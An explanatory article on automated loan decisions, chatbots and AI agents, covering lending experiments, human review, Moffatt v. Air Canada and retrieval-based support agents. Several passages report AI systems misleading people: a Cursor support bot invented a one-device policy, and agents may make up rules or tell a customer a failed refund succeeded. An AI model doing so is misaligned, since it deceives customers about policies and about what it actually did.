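# Automated Replies, Decisions and Contracts Without Human Judgement: Errors, Accountability and Human Review

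## How inquiries, applications and contracts are handled without a person

Banks, insurers, shops and public agencies increasingly let software answer people's questions, decide their applications and conclude contracts with them without an employee looking at the individual case. An automated decision is an outcome that software produces for a particular person or firm, using fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model (a program that interprets and writes text). If the outcome takes effect with no meaningful human involvement, European data protection law treats it as "solely automated" and gives the person extra rights. The organisation that uses such a system on its customers or citizens is called the deployer, though a separate vendor often built the system.

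Lenders began to score applicants statistically in the 1950s, and from the 1970s large firms linked their computers so that one company's stock system could send a purchase order directly to a supplier's. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the US mortgage market, have run automated underwriting for more than 30 years, according to WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026). Scripted chatbots spread across company websites in the 2010s, and after 2022 language models began to replace the scripts. The newest systems are AI agents, which use a language model to take actions, such as issuing a refund or placing an order, as well as to write text.

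### One loan in six steps

Suppose a customer asks a lender about borrowing €8,000, then applies and signs the contract. Her case goes through intake, sorting, decision, reply, execution and, if something goes wrong, complaint.

A clerk at a branch counter used to answer a loan applicant's questions, hand over a form and ask about anything left blank. Some borrowers now get part of that help from AI assistants before they contact a lender. In PwC's *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026* (2026), 31% of 4,100 consumers said they typically use AI assistants to research loans, compared with 43% who use lenders' own websites. Once they contact the lender, a chatbot or AI agent takes their questions, a web form collects their data, and software checks it. Upstart, a US company that runs a lending platform for banks and credit unions, uses its models to verify income and identity, detect fraud and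 identify "loan stacking" (one person taking out several loans at about the same time), according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

Staff used to sort applications by hand and pass the difficult ones to a senior colleague. *Automated Loan Decisioning*, from the software vendor dotData, describes how software now sorts them into three queues. Applications in the green queue, typically from people with high credit scores and little debt relative to income, are approved automatically. Those that trip a "knock-out rule" go to the red queue and are refused automatically. The yellow queue holds the uncertain cases, which a person reviews. *Loan Origination Automation*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, describes much the same split, with experts handling complex or high-risk applications and software handling the rest from end to end. Because the sorting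 itself decides the green and red cases, whoever sets the boundaries of the yellow queue determines how many applications a person reviews.

Applications in the yellow queue are handled much as they always were. An underwriter (the employee who judges the risk of a loan) reads the file, may phone the applicant, and decides whether to approve the loan, for how much and at what rate. For all other applicants, a program computes the decision, amount and rate in seconds.

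The customer then needs a reply. A clerk would write or phone, and could tell her what would have changed the answer. Without a clerk, software fills in a template or an AI agent writes a new message. An agent that writes freely may make wrong or unauthorised statements, so some organisations restrict it to wording they have approved beforehand. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* describes one such agent, which handles order-status requests on two of L'Oréal's brand websites.

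At the execution stage, the customer signs the contract on a screen and the software sends the money. A clerk used to check the signature and release the funds. Legal formalities still limit automation at this stage. Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated only if no employee had to step in from the first rate request to the funding. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, it counts only the steps up to approval, because local requirements and outside parties make human action necessary before the money moves. Even by this looser measure, only a little over a quarter of its home loans were fully automated in early 2026, according to Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

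The last stage is the complaint. A refused customer could once go back to the clerk, who knew the file and could reopen it. In an automated process, her complaint may be the first time anyone reads the case. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in two Dutch agencies. After 1986 a computer decided student grant applications, and an official saw one only if the applicant formally objected. After 1990 roadside cameras and a central computer produced most speeding fines, and a person looked at the case only if the driver appealed. Early penalty notices did not include the collection agency's telephone number.

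### What the clerk supplied besides the form

The clerk in these stories did five things the form had no field for: they noticed that a case was odd, used soft information, bent a rule, stopped the process, and answered for the result.

An application can pass the check on every field and still make no sense as a whole. An experienced clerk would question it without knowing in advance what to look for, but rules and scores detect only the kinds of oddity they were designed to detect. Within those limits, software can do better than any clerk because it can compare all cases at once. For example, the Australian online retailer Kogan asks customers for photographs of damaged goods, and its system detects when the same picture appears in different claims, as its technology chief explained in iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service*.

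Soft information means facts that are relevant to a case but don't fit any field on the form, such as an applicant's explanation of a missed payment. The magazine International Finance gives the hypothetical example of a small business that reports a loss after a supply-chain shock but holds strong long-term contracts. A human underwriter may see the loss as temporary. A model based mainly on past defaults has the loss in its data but may have no field for the contracts.

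An official who bends a rule is using discretion, the power to depart from the standard outcome because of the circumstances of a case. A Dutch police officer could once let a speeding driver go with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis found that under the automated scheme, the fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast was the same whatever the circumstances, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

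This freedom did not always help applicants, and losing some of it to automation is an improvement. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. But they also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

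A clerk who had typed several absurd letters in a row could stop and fetch a supervisor. Clerks seldom used this power, so it is easy to overlook. A program continues until someone outside it intervenes or it reaches a limit its designer built in. The law firm HSF Kramer advises companies to weigh the savings from automation against the cost of testing and verification, since a faulty system can make errors in all the cases it handles.

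The clerk and the superior who countersigned were identifiable people who could answer for the result. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the clerk's power passes to the people who design the system, because they choose how to define vague terms and how to turn a statute into a decision tree. In the grants system, the designers coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. No official had made that error in any individual file, so there was no one at the counter to ask about it.

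### Rules, scores and agents

How much of the clerk's work a system can replace depends on how it reaches an outcome. A system of fixed rules applies conditions that people wrote, such as refusing an applicant who is under 18, or fining a car's owner a set amount if the car was 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access to the rules can find the rule that produced a result. Early mortgage software at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac worked this way, checking whether an application met set criteria. Bovens and Zouridis observe that law with an if/then structure is easy to put into such a system. It is hard to do this with a statute that only lists interests for an official to weigh.

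A statistical score replaces the written condition with an estimate from past cases. In a common version the lender takes old loans whose outcome it knows and fits weights to facts about the borrowers, then applies those weights to a new applicant:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that she will default, the $x$'s are facts such as income and existing debt, and the $w$'s are the weights. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to set a cut-off, and a simple way is to compare expected gain with expected loss. If the lender earns $G$ when a borrower repays and loses $L$ when she defaults, lending pays on average as long as $(1-p)G > pL$, which means $p < G/(G+L)$. With a gain of €600 and a loss of €5,400, the cut-off is 10%, so an applicant at 9.9% gets the loan and one at 10.1% does not, though their estimated risks are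 almost the same. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, which usually makes them harder to explain. Fannie Mae added such models to its underwriting tool in January 2026, WTOP reports.

An AI agent starts from free text. The deployer gives the language model written instructions and a set of tools, for example one that looks up an order and another that issues a refund. The model interprets the customer's message, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it can write an answer or passes the case to a person (escalation). Developers don't have to foresee every phrasing, as they did with older bots, which were weak for that reason. Kogan's first, rule-based bot resolved about 6% of incoming inquiries. The agent that replaced it handles ten kinds of request, including "where is my order?", for which it takes the status directly from the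 company's order system. That question makes up roughly 60% of Kogan's incoming requests, according to iTnews, but this figure doesn't measure how many of them the agent settles. The drawback of the agent's flexibility is that two customers who word the same problem differently can get different outcomes, and no single rule or weight accounts for the difference.

Real processes mix all of these. For the €8,000 loan, an agent might answer the applicant's questions, fixed rules might screen out underage applicants, and a score might set the rate. Someone investigating a bad outcome has to find out which part produced it.

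### Where the person stands

A process without a clerk usually still involves people. A person can decide each case, approve each decision the software proposes, monitor many cases, or be available on request. The last three arrangements can include human review, in which a person who can change the outcome examines an individual case before or after the outcome takes effect.

The Dutch grants office moved through several of these arrangements. Officials decided every application until the mid-1960s, when the first computers arrived to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed each decision and an official approved it. The official was still formally responsible, but Bovens and Zouridis write that officials merely pressed a button to accept, so this was nominal review. The 1986 reform removed this step, and from then on only students who objected could reach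 an official. Some early evidence suggests that the middle stage was the worst of the three. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of expert systems (programs that apply coded legal rules) in which Groothuis and Svensson found that most errors arose where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily, but that full support improved the legal quality of decisions.

Many lenders now prefer to have a person monitor the automated system. The monitor watches for changes in refusal rates and unusual runs of cases, and handles the files that the system escalates. International Finance describes loan officers moving into this role, in which they review borderline applications, explain decisions to customers and monitor the models' outputs, while people still give final approval to complex or high-value loans.

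Having staff review cases only on request costs the deployer least, but customers must then spot errors themselves and know how to object. Bovens and Zouridis wanted to strengthen this arrangement with hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances the program doesn't account for, and with a guarantee that a member of staff will assess an individual's situation if asked.

A single loan process can have people in every position at once. Software approves the green queue while a risk team monitors the totals, an underwriter decides the yellow queue, a manager signs off the largest loans, and a complaints officer responds if anyone objects. "A human in the loop" is therefore a very vague description of such a process unless it specifies the step and the person's position.

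### Why organisations automate, and how far they have gone

The usual motive is cost per case. Once the system is running, one more routine application costs a lender almost nothing, and FICO's pitch to lenders is that manual processing ties up skilled underwriters on cases that need no skill. Companies that adopt AI agents expect their customer-service costs to fall by 20%, according to a survey by the software company Salesforce that Exame's *Inteligência artificial pode aliviar uma velha dor de cabeça dos brasileiros* (2026) reports. That is a hope, collected by a firm that sells agents. (Lending experiments give measured results.)

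Speed is another reason to automate, though faster handling does not always require removing people. By giving its advisers better tools, L'Oréal cut the average time they spend on a case from seven minutes to about two and a half across 25 North American brands. Software also works at night and on Sundays, and it is consistent, so its handling of a case won't depend on whether someone came by car.

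Figures on how much is automated vary widely depending on what is counted. Upstart reports that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were fully automated. OppFi (2026), a US company that arranges high-interest consumer loans with partner banks, reports that 81.2% of its approved loans in the second quarter were decided without a loan processor or underwriter. Both percentages leave out refusals. At Upstart only 19.2% of rate requests ended in a loan, so the 91% excludes about four in five requests, which were either abandoned by the customer or refused. Judging such a process would also require the share of refusals that a person looked at, which these figures don't include.

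Salesforce's *Inside the Seventh Edition of the State of Service Report*, based on responses from 6,500 service professionals, estimates that AI resolved 30% of customer service cases in 2025 and forecasts that it will resolve 50% by 2027.

British financial firms appear far more cautious than Upstart, though the difference is smaller than it looks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of firms were using AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports from the same survey that only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Another 55% involved some automated decision-making, and in about a quarter of those the model made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. The survey makes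 the difference from Upstart look larger because it counts uses, and one use can process a dozen applications or a million. It also covers only AI, so a lender that refuses people using a simple list of rules may not appear in it.

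## What lending experiments show about removing human judgement

An organisation planning one of these processes first has to decide whether to remove the person at all. The best evidence comes from lending, because repayment or default eventually shows whether the decision to grant a loan was sound. Some lenders have also had people and software decide similar applications at the same time, so researchers can compare the two.

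### Two million car-loan applications

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large US car lender that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. In 2013 the lender introduced software that could decide applications without a person. It kept its human underwriters and gave each application a 50% chance of going to the software. About 2 million applications were assigned this way, and they led to about 140,000 loans. Because the assignment was random, differences between the software's loans and the underwriters' loans should come from how the applications were decided.

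The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than loans approved by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. In absolute terms, the software added 2.7 percentage points to an average profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and lowered the default rate by 1.6 points in a high-risk portfolio where about 23% of borrowers defaulted. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate part of the profit. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the profit gap was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

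The software used a simple statistical score based on a regression equation, according to the appendix by Jansen and colleagues. The underwriters used a guideline that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. Because these tiers were fairly coarse, some of the software's advantage may come from finer pricing. The underwriters were also slightly less consistent than the software, setting rates that differed more from those predicted using details of the borrower, car and dealer.

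The software's loans were more profitable for the lender, but their interest rates were about 0.44 percentage points higher, or 0.29 points after Jansen and colleagues allowed for differences between the loans. The average rate was about 19%. On a five-year loan of $15,000, an extra 0.44 points costs the borrower about $3.60 a month, or some $220 in total. That is nearly 1.5% of the sum lent, so higher rates could explain a substantial part of the 2.7-point gain in profit, although defaults and early repayments would reduce that share. Borrowers defaulted less often, which is good for them too. The experiment can't show what happened to the people the software refused, or whether they would have repaid.

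### Hard cases and bent rules

The software's advantage was largest on complex loans. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by the expected size of a statistical model's error in predicting whether the loan would default. The profit gap also varied by type of borrower, from 5.3 points among people with low credit scores and high debts relative to income to 2.6 points among people with high scores and low debts. In the published abstract, they describe people and software as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans, which seems to slightly understate the software's advantage given the 2.6-point gap.

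In this experiment, staff did worst on the uncertain applications. That is awkward for lenders that approve the easy ones automatically and give the uncertain ones to staff.

One explanation is that people struggle to weigh many facts at once. Another is agency conflict, in which an employee who makes decisions for an employer has different interests from the employer's. The lender restricted loans to high-risk borrowers above 125% of the car's value. An underwriter needed an exception to exceed that limit and had to charge a higher rate. Dealers auctioned each loan among several lenders, so it helped that underwriters could offer a competitive rate on loans just below the limit. Underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed, according to Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference. They therefore had a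 reason to favour risky borrowers whose loans were just under the limit.

The data fit this account. Just below 125%, people approved borrowers with lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the software did, and at lower interest rates. After three years, the software's loans in this band had a default rate 8 percentage points lower, a 38% reduction. The software's profit advantage was 27.9% in this band, compared with 10.2% overall.

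Indarte asked whether the two explanations are separate. Complex loans might also be easier to manipulate, and poor results on them would then be evidence of self-interest more than of limited ability. She suggested testing whether underwriters exploited the 125% line more often on complex loans. The distinction matters to an employer because a better pay scheme might correct self-interest but would do little for limited ability.

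### When the past stops being a guide

The experiment took place in stable economic times. A score fitted to past loans is reliable only if new borrowers behave like earlier ones with the same characteristics, and they may not after a sudden shock. Khoei (2025) tested this in *When Models Fail* with US car loans made before and after COVID-19 struck.

No lender in her data assigned applications at random, so she looked for a substitute. Two lenders, the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, automated far more approvals above certain credit scores. At Nissan, the probability that software approved a loan jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen it jumped by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. A borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719, so a jump in defaults at the same threshold probably comes from automation. This is a regression discontinuity design,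 and its basic estimate is a ratio:

$$\text{effect of automation} = \frac{\text{jump in default rate at the threshold}}{\text{jump in share of loans automated at the threshold}}$$

Khoei then compared the effect before and after the pandemic, so the design is also a difference-in-differences. Her sample included about 180,000 loans with scores within 20 points of a threshold.

Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference between automated and human decisions. This fits the randomised experiment better than it may seem, because the thresholds lie at fairly high credit scores, where the software's advantage was smaller. Afterwards, the default rate of automated loans rose relative to that of human-approved loans by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months of the loan, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months. The 12-month figure is significant only at the 10% level.

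These effects are enormous for a sample in which only 2.7% of borrowers defaulted within three years, partly because of how they are calculated. Once Khoei pooled the thresholds and added her controls, crossing a threshold after the pandemic began raised the automated share by only about 5.6 percentage points. Dividing the rise in defaults, roughly 0.8 points, by 0.056 gives the three-year estimate of 14.3 points. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 26 points, so the direction of the result is much more believable than its size.

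Her second comparison gives more plausible numbers. Across some 4.5 million loans, she compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both software and people. After the pandemic began, the default rate rose more at the fully automated lenders than at the others, by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 and 2.6 within 36. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with below-median credit scores. This comparison is easier to criticise on other grounds, because the two groups served different customers before the pandemic and may have had other differences that aren't in the data.

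Khoei thinks that human underwriters anticipated the change. Government support and payment holidays had temporarily inflated credit scores, but underwriters could learn from the news which industries were about to lay people off. She finds that automated loans became larger relative to the value of the car, and she interprets this as underwriters tightening their terms while the software's rules stayed the same. Her explanation is an inference, because the data include the loan terms but not the underwriters' reasons. Automated loans also became more expensive after the shock, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

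When conditions change, a lender could move applications from software to human underwriters, but only if it has enough of them. Lenders with mixed systems shifted only about 2.6 percentage points of their loans to underwriters, according to Khoei, because their existing staff had little spare time and new underwriters take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters. The gap narrowed in the third year after the shock, probably because lenders had by then updated their models with newer repayment data. Anyone who wants to rely on human judgement during a shock therefore has to employ and train the staff beforehand.

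### What people add to a recommendation

In many organisations, software recommends a decision and a person makes it. Whether that person improves on the recommendation depends largely on what relevant information she has that the software lacks.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the role of human judgement with 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All of the suppliers used a credit-information platform whose model gave every customer a score and a recommended credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering that limit, and asked them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

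With more discretion, the suppliers' lending moved further from the recommendations, by 18% more than in the control group, while their total lending stayed about the same. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Their portfolios performed better overall, but Costello and colleagues traced the improvement in credit risk to one group of customers, private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for publicly listed firms or for private firms that used social media. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made credit risk worse but brought in more orders. A supplier might reasonably accept that trade-off, which the credit model wasn't built to consider.

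The study followed these suppliers for only three months, and one of its authors sat on the platform's advisory board. It also measured the value of giving more discretion to suppliers who already had some, so it doesn't show what would happen if nobody could depart from the score.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how loan officers use their discretion, at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Officers made all the lending decisions until 2020, and software replaced them from 2021. The company brought officers back in mid-2023 because a legal cap on interest rates prevented the software from charging enough to cover high risks, and it was rejecting too many applicants. Since then, the software has recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and an officer has made the decision after meeting the applicant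 online for about 30 minutes.

The officers often disagreed with the software, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. On average, they lent more than the software recommended, for longer and at a lower interest rate (14.5% rather than 18.2%). Chen and colleagues estimated the profit that each of about 18,500 loans would have earned on the software's terms. The officers' changes lowered profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent, because a small number of very bad decisions pulled the average down. The median change was close to zero, and the officers' terms earned more than the software's would have on 52% of loans.

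That average deserves little weight. The estimate assumes that a borrower would have repaid just as reliably at the software's higher interest rate, which biases the result in the software's favour. For most of these loans the software recommended lending nothing, so the estimate counts profit from loans it would have refused, on terms the borrowers never received. The data also leave out everyone the officers turned away.

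Chen and colleagues searched the comments in which officers explained their decisions for soft information, such as that an applicant with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, or that a client's son was willing to share the interest payments. When the comments mentioned family support, the officer's contribution to profit was about 0.9 percentage points higher than on other loans. The difference was about 0.6 points when the comments explained a lawsuit, and about 0.5 when they gave details of the borrower's suppliers and customers.

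Other circumstances lowered the officer's contribution. It was about 1.05 points lower when officer and borrower came from the same home town, about 0.7 points lower when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues, about 0.6 points lower in the last working hour on Fridays, and about 0.4 points lower in the half-hour before dinner. The largest effect in the study was a drop of 1.4 points when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, which makes a case more complicated. These are correlations, but they come from comparing decisions by the same officer, so they don't just reflect differences in ability between officers.

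Changing how officers were paid altered some of these effects. In July 2024 the company began to give the default rate of an officer's past loans the same weight in pay as the number approved. Afterwards, soft information added more to profit and home-town ties did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more, perhaps because officers were trying harder on each case and tired sooner.

A person adds much less when they have no information beyond what the model has. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to advise on whether to invest in personal loans. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI model did, and never met the borrowers. After seeing the model's risk rating, they departed from its recommendation in 30% of cases. Their final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's,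 a difference that could be due to chance.

The bankers did affect customers, though. Yang and colleagues gave 130 bank customers advice on ten loans, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if a banker had been involved. A further experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust, and that customers didn't think the advice was more accurate. Following the advice left these customers better off, but customers may also trust bad advice more if a banker is involved. An organisation that adds a person to a process may therefore gain its customers' trust without making fewer mistakes.

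### Discrimination by loan officers

Discretion also allows prejudice to influence lending decisions. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve but bore no credit risk, so they had no financial reason to avoid firms that might default.

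Black-owned firms got their Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. They were least likely to get one from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement had the most influence, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary of an earlier version of the study. Most tellingly, when banks automated their processing during the programme, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Howell and colleagues found that differences in how firms applied, existing bank relationships, firm performance and fraud rates could not fully explain the pattern.

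Besides removing bias from decisions, automation made small loans worth processing and let banks serve a wider area. Because the government carried the risk, these lenders didn't need to predict who would repay. Ordinary lenders do, and a score fitted to past loans can produce disparities of its own. Indarte cites research by Fuster and colleagues finding that algorithmic lending can widen racial gaps. Automation removes the loan officer's prejudice, but the lender still has to test the score for unequal results.

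### How the findings fit together

These studies seem to disagree about whether people help, but a simple model can accommodate most of them. Suppose a score misjudges an applicant's default risk, and the loan officer knows something that accounts for part of the error. Call that part $s$. When she corrects the score, she also adds a steady lean $b$, which comes from self-interest or prejudice, and a random slip $e$, which varies with her workload and mood. If these parts are independent and $s$ and $e$ average out to zero, her correction makes the estimate more accurate (in terms of average squared error) only when

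$$\operatorname{Var}(s) > b^2 + \operatorname{Var}(e)$$

Suppose a loan officer's knowledge is typically worth 3 percentage points of default risk, her bias is 2 points and her random errors are typically 2 points. She helps slightly, because the square of her knowledge (9) is larger than the sum of the squares of her bias and random errors (4 + 4 = 8). If her random errors grow to 3 points at the end of a long day, that sum rises to 13 and the lender would do better to use the score alone.

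Software is the better choice when the lender has many past cases with known outcomes, conditions are stable and the relevant facts are already in the file. The case for software is stronger if staff are paid for approving applications or know the applicants personally. People do better when they can learn something important that isn't in the file, for example by talking to the applicant. They are also useful after a sudden change, when credit scores become less accurate and some of the reasons are widely known.

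Whether human judgement helps with a hard case depends partly on why the case is hard. The complex car loans were hard because there were many risk factors to weigh, and the equation did better than human judgement on them. The private firms without accounts or social media were hard because the model had little data about them, so the suppliers' own knowledge helped. A lender can't tell from a score near the cut-off why a case is hard, so if it refers cases to staff on that basis alone, it will send them many that the software handles better.

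The employer controls some of these factors. It can reduce officers' bias by paying them according to how loans turn out, and reduce their mistakes by giving them lighter workloads. It can also give them time to talk to applicants, as the Chinese lender did, so that they have more useful information. An underwriter who only rereads the data the model has already used is very unlikely to improve on the model.

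### Tasks where nobody sees the errors

Even in lending, feedback is incomplete and slow. A lender sees which approved borrowers default, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Some lenders could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants they would normally refuse, though this would cause more defaults. The damage Khoei measured was barely detectable after one year and largest after three, by which time a lender would have made many more loans with the same model.

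Many other decisions produce no such feedback. If an agency wrongly refuses a benefit and the claimant gives up, the file looks the same as one for a correct refusal. A shop may never hear from a customer who followed a wrong answer from its chatbot. The car lender's equation did well because it was fitted to defaults. Without recorded outcomes like these, developers usually have to fit a model to earlier human decisions, so it learns to copy the staff, including their mistakes. The organisation also cannot tell whether its reviewers' changes improve the decisions.

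The findings about people probably apply outside lending better than the findings about software do. Officials and claims handlers also get tired, have targets to meet and know some of the people they deal with. The lending studies don't suggest that software would beat them at a task where nobody has recorded the right answers. In public administration, discretion also has a purpose other than prediction. An official who makes an exception for hardship isn't estimating a risk, so no later default could prove her right or wrong.

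These studies also tested scoring models rather than AI agents. Agents answer less consistently, which brings back some of the random errors that the car lender's equation avoided, so a deployer shouldn't assume that an agent would achieve the same 10.2% gain. Where outcomes are missing, the deployer can at least have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers, and then investigate the disagreements. This measures agreement with experts, who may also be wrong, so it is weaker evidence than data on loan defaults.

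## Answering inquiries with chatbots and AI agents

Customers seldom report a chatbot's wrong answers, so it helps the deployer to know beforehand where an answer can go wrong. That depends on how the chatbot puts the answer together.

### From question to answer

Suppose a customer wants to return an unopened coffee machine 40 days after she bought it. The shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 last year. She types into the chat window to ask whether she can still return it.

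The agent starts by searching the shop's policies. Developers usually cut help pages and staff manuals into short passages and use a model to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. The software turns the customer's question into a vector $q$ in the same way and fetches the passages whose vectors $d$ are most similar to it, often by this measure:

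$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A value close to 1 means that the passage is about the customer's topic, but the passage may no longer be in force. Two versions of the returns page that differ only in "60 days" and "30 days" get nearly the same value, so if someone left the old page in the collection, the agent may fetch it and promise a refund that the shop no longer gives. A better language model helps only a little, since nothing on the old page shows that a newer one exists. The shop has to remove outdated pages or label them with dates that the search takes into account.

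The model then drafts a reply from its instructions, the passages and the conversation so far. If the passages don't cover part of the question, the model may invent a plausible rule. This could happen, for example, if the customer adds that the machine was a gift and no passage mentions gifts. Developers reduce such inventions by instructing the model to answer only from the passages and to indicate when they don't cover the question. Some add a second model that compares each sentence of the draft with the passages. This check can catch an invented rule, but it won't flag an accurate summary of an outdated page.

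To pay the refund, the agent uses a tool. The model writes a short structured request with an order number and an amount, and ordinary software carries it out. The model can choose the wrong one of two orders, refund a whole order instead of one item, send the request twice after a slow response, or tell the customer that her money is on its way when the request failed. Limits work best when they are built into the tool. If the refund software rejects amounts above the purchase price, it will do so whatever the customer writes. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions depends on the model following it every time, even when a customer tries to talk it into an exception.

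The last step is escalation to a person. The deployer decides what triggers it, such as a request for a person, a failed tool call, a sensitive topic, or a question without a matching passage. If the triggers are too narrow, or nobody is on duty to take the case, the agent keeps sending the customer the same help article. Companies don't always have a strong reason to fix this. Outsource Accelerator's *California Law Requires Humans in Customer Service* describes "deflection-first" support at food-delivery firms, where chatbots are the first line for every complaint. If managers judge such a system by the share of conversations that never reach an employee, they count customers who give up as successes.

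Agents avoid most of these faults when customers ask where an order is, because there is no policy to interpret. Disputes are much harder. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* cites older figures from the research firm Gartner showing that chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's agents probably do better on both, but billing disputes still often depend on facts that the company and the customer disagree about.

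### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the best-known legal case about a wrong chatbot answer, concerned a few hundred Canadian dollars. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out requests made after the trip.

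Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said whether a customer could claim it afterwards, so the call didn't correct the mistake either. Moffatt applied on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, a representative admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, but Moffatt said they never accepted it.

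Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The well-known phrase "separate legal entity" comes from Rivers's summary of this argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

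To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page was not a defence, because Air Canada couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another or check one against the other. Moffatt's behaviour, including the persistent emails, was consistent with the claim that they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't file them, so that defence failed for lack of proof.

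Moffatt had claimed $880. Rivers added taxes and charges to the $380 fares, concluded that the two flights should have cost $979.48, and subtracted this from the $1,630.36 that he took Moffatt to have paid. That left $650.88 in damages, and with interest and tribunal fees Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The two tickets actually add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low. The adjudicator was human.)

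The decision's reach is less clear than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal academics that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) saw it as a small step from earlier law, under which companies were already responsible for their pre-programmed tools. A company that filed its contract terms and had a lawyer might also do better than Air Canada.

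The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot made up its answer, although people often cite the case as an example of AI doing so. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in November 2022, before language models had begun to replace scripted bots. The reply may well have come from a script that someone wrote wrongly or forgot to update. This made no difference to Air Canada's liability, since Rivers's reasoning applies equally to an outdated script and an invented rule.

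### Policies that nobody wrote

In April 2025, a customer support bot for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, invented a company policy. Because of a technical fault, some subscribers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, the bot replied, under the name "Sam", that a new policy limited each subscription to a single device. Other programmers read about the reply online, and several announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised and said that customers could use as many machines as they liked. Cursor then began to label its AI-written support emails.

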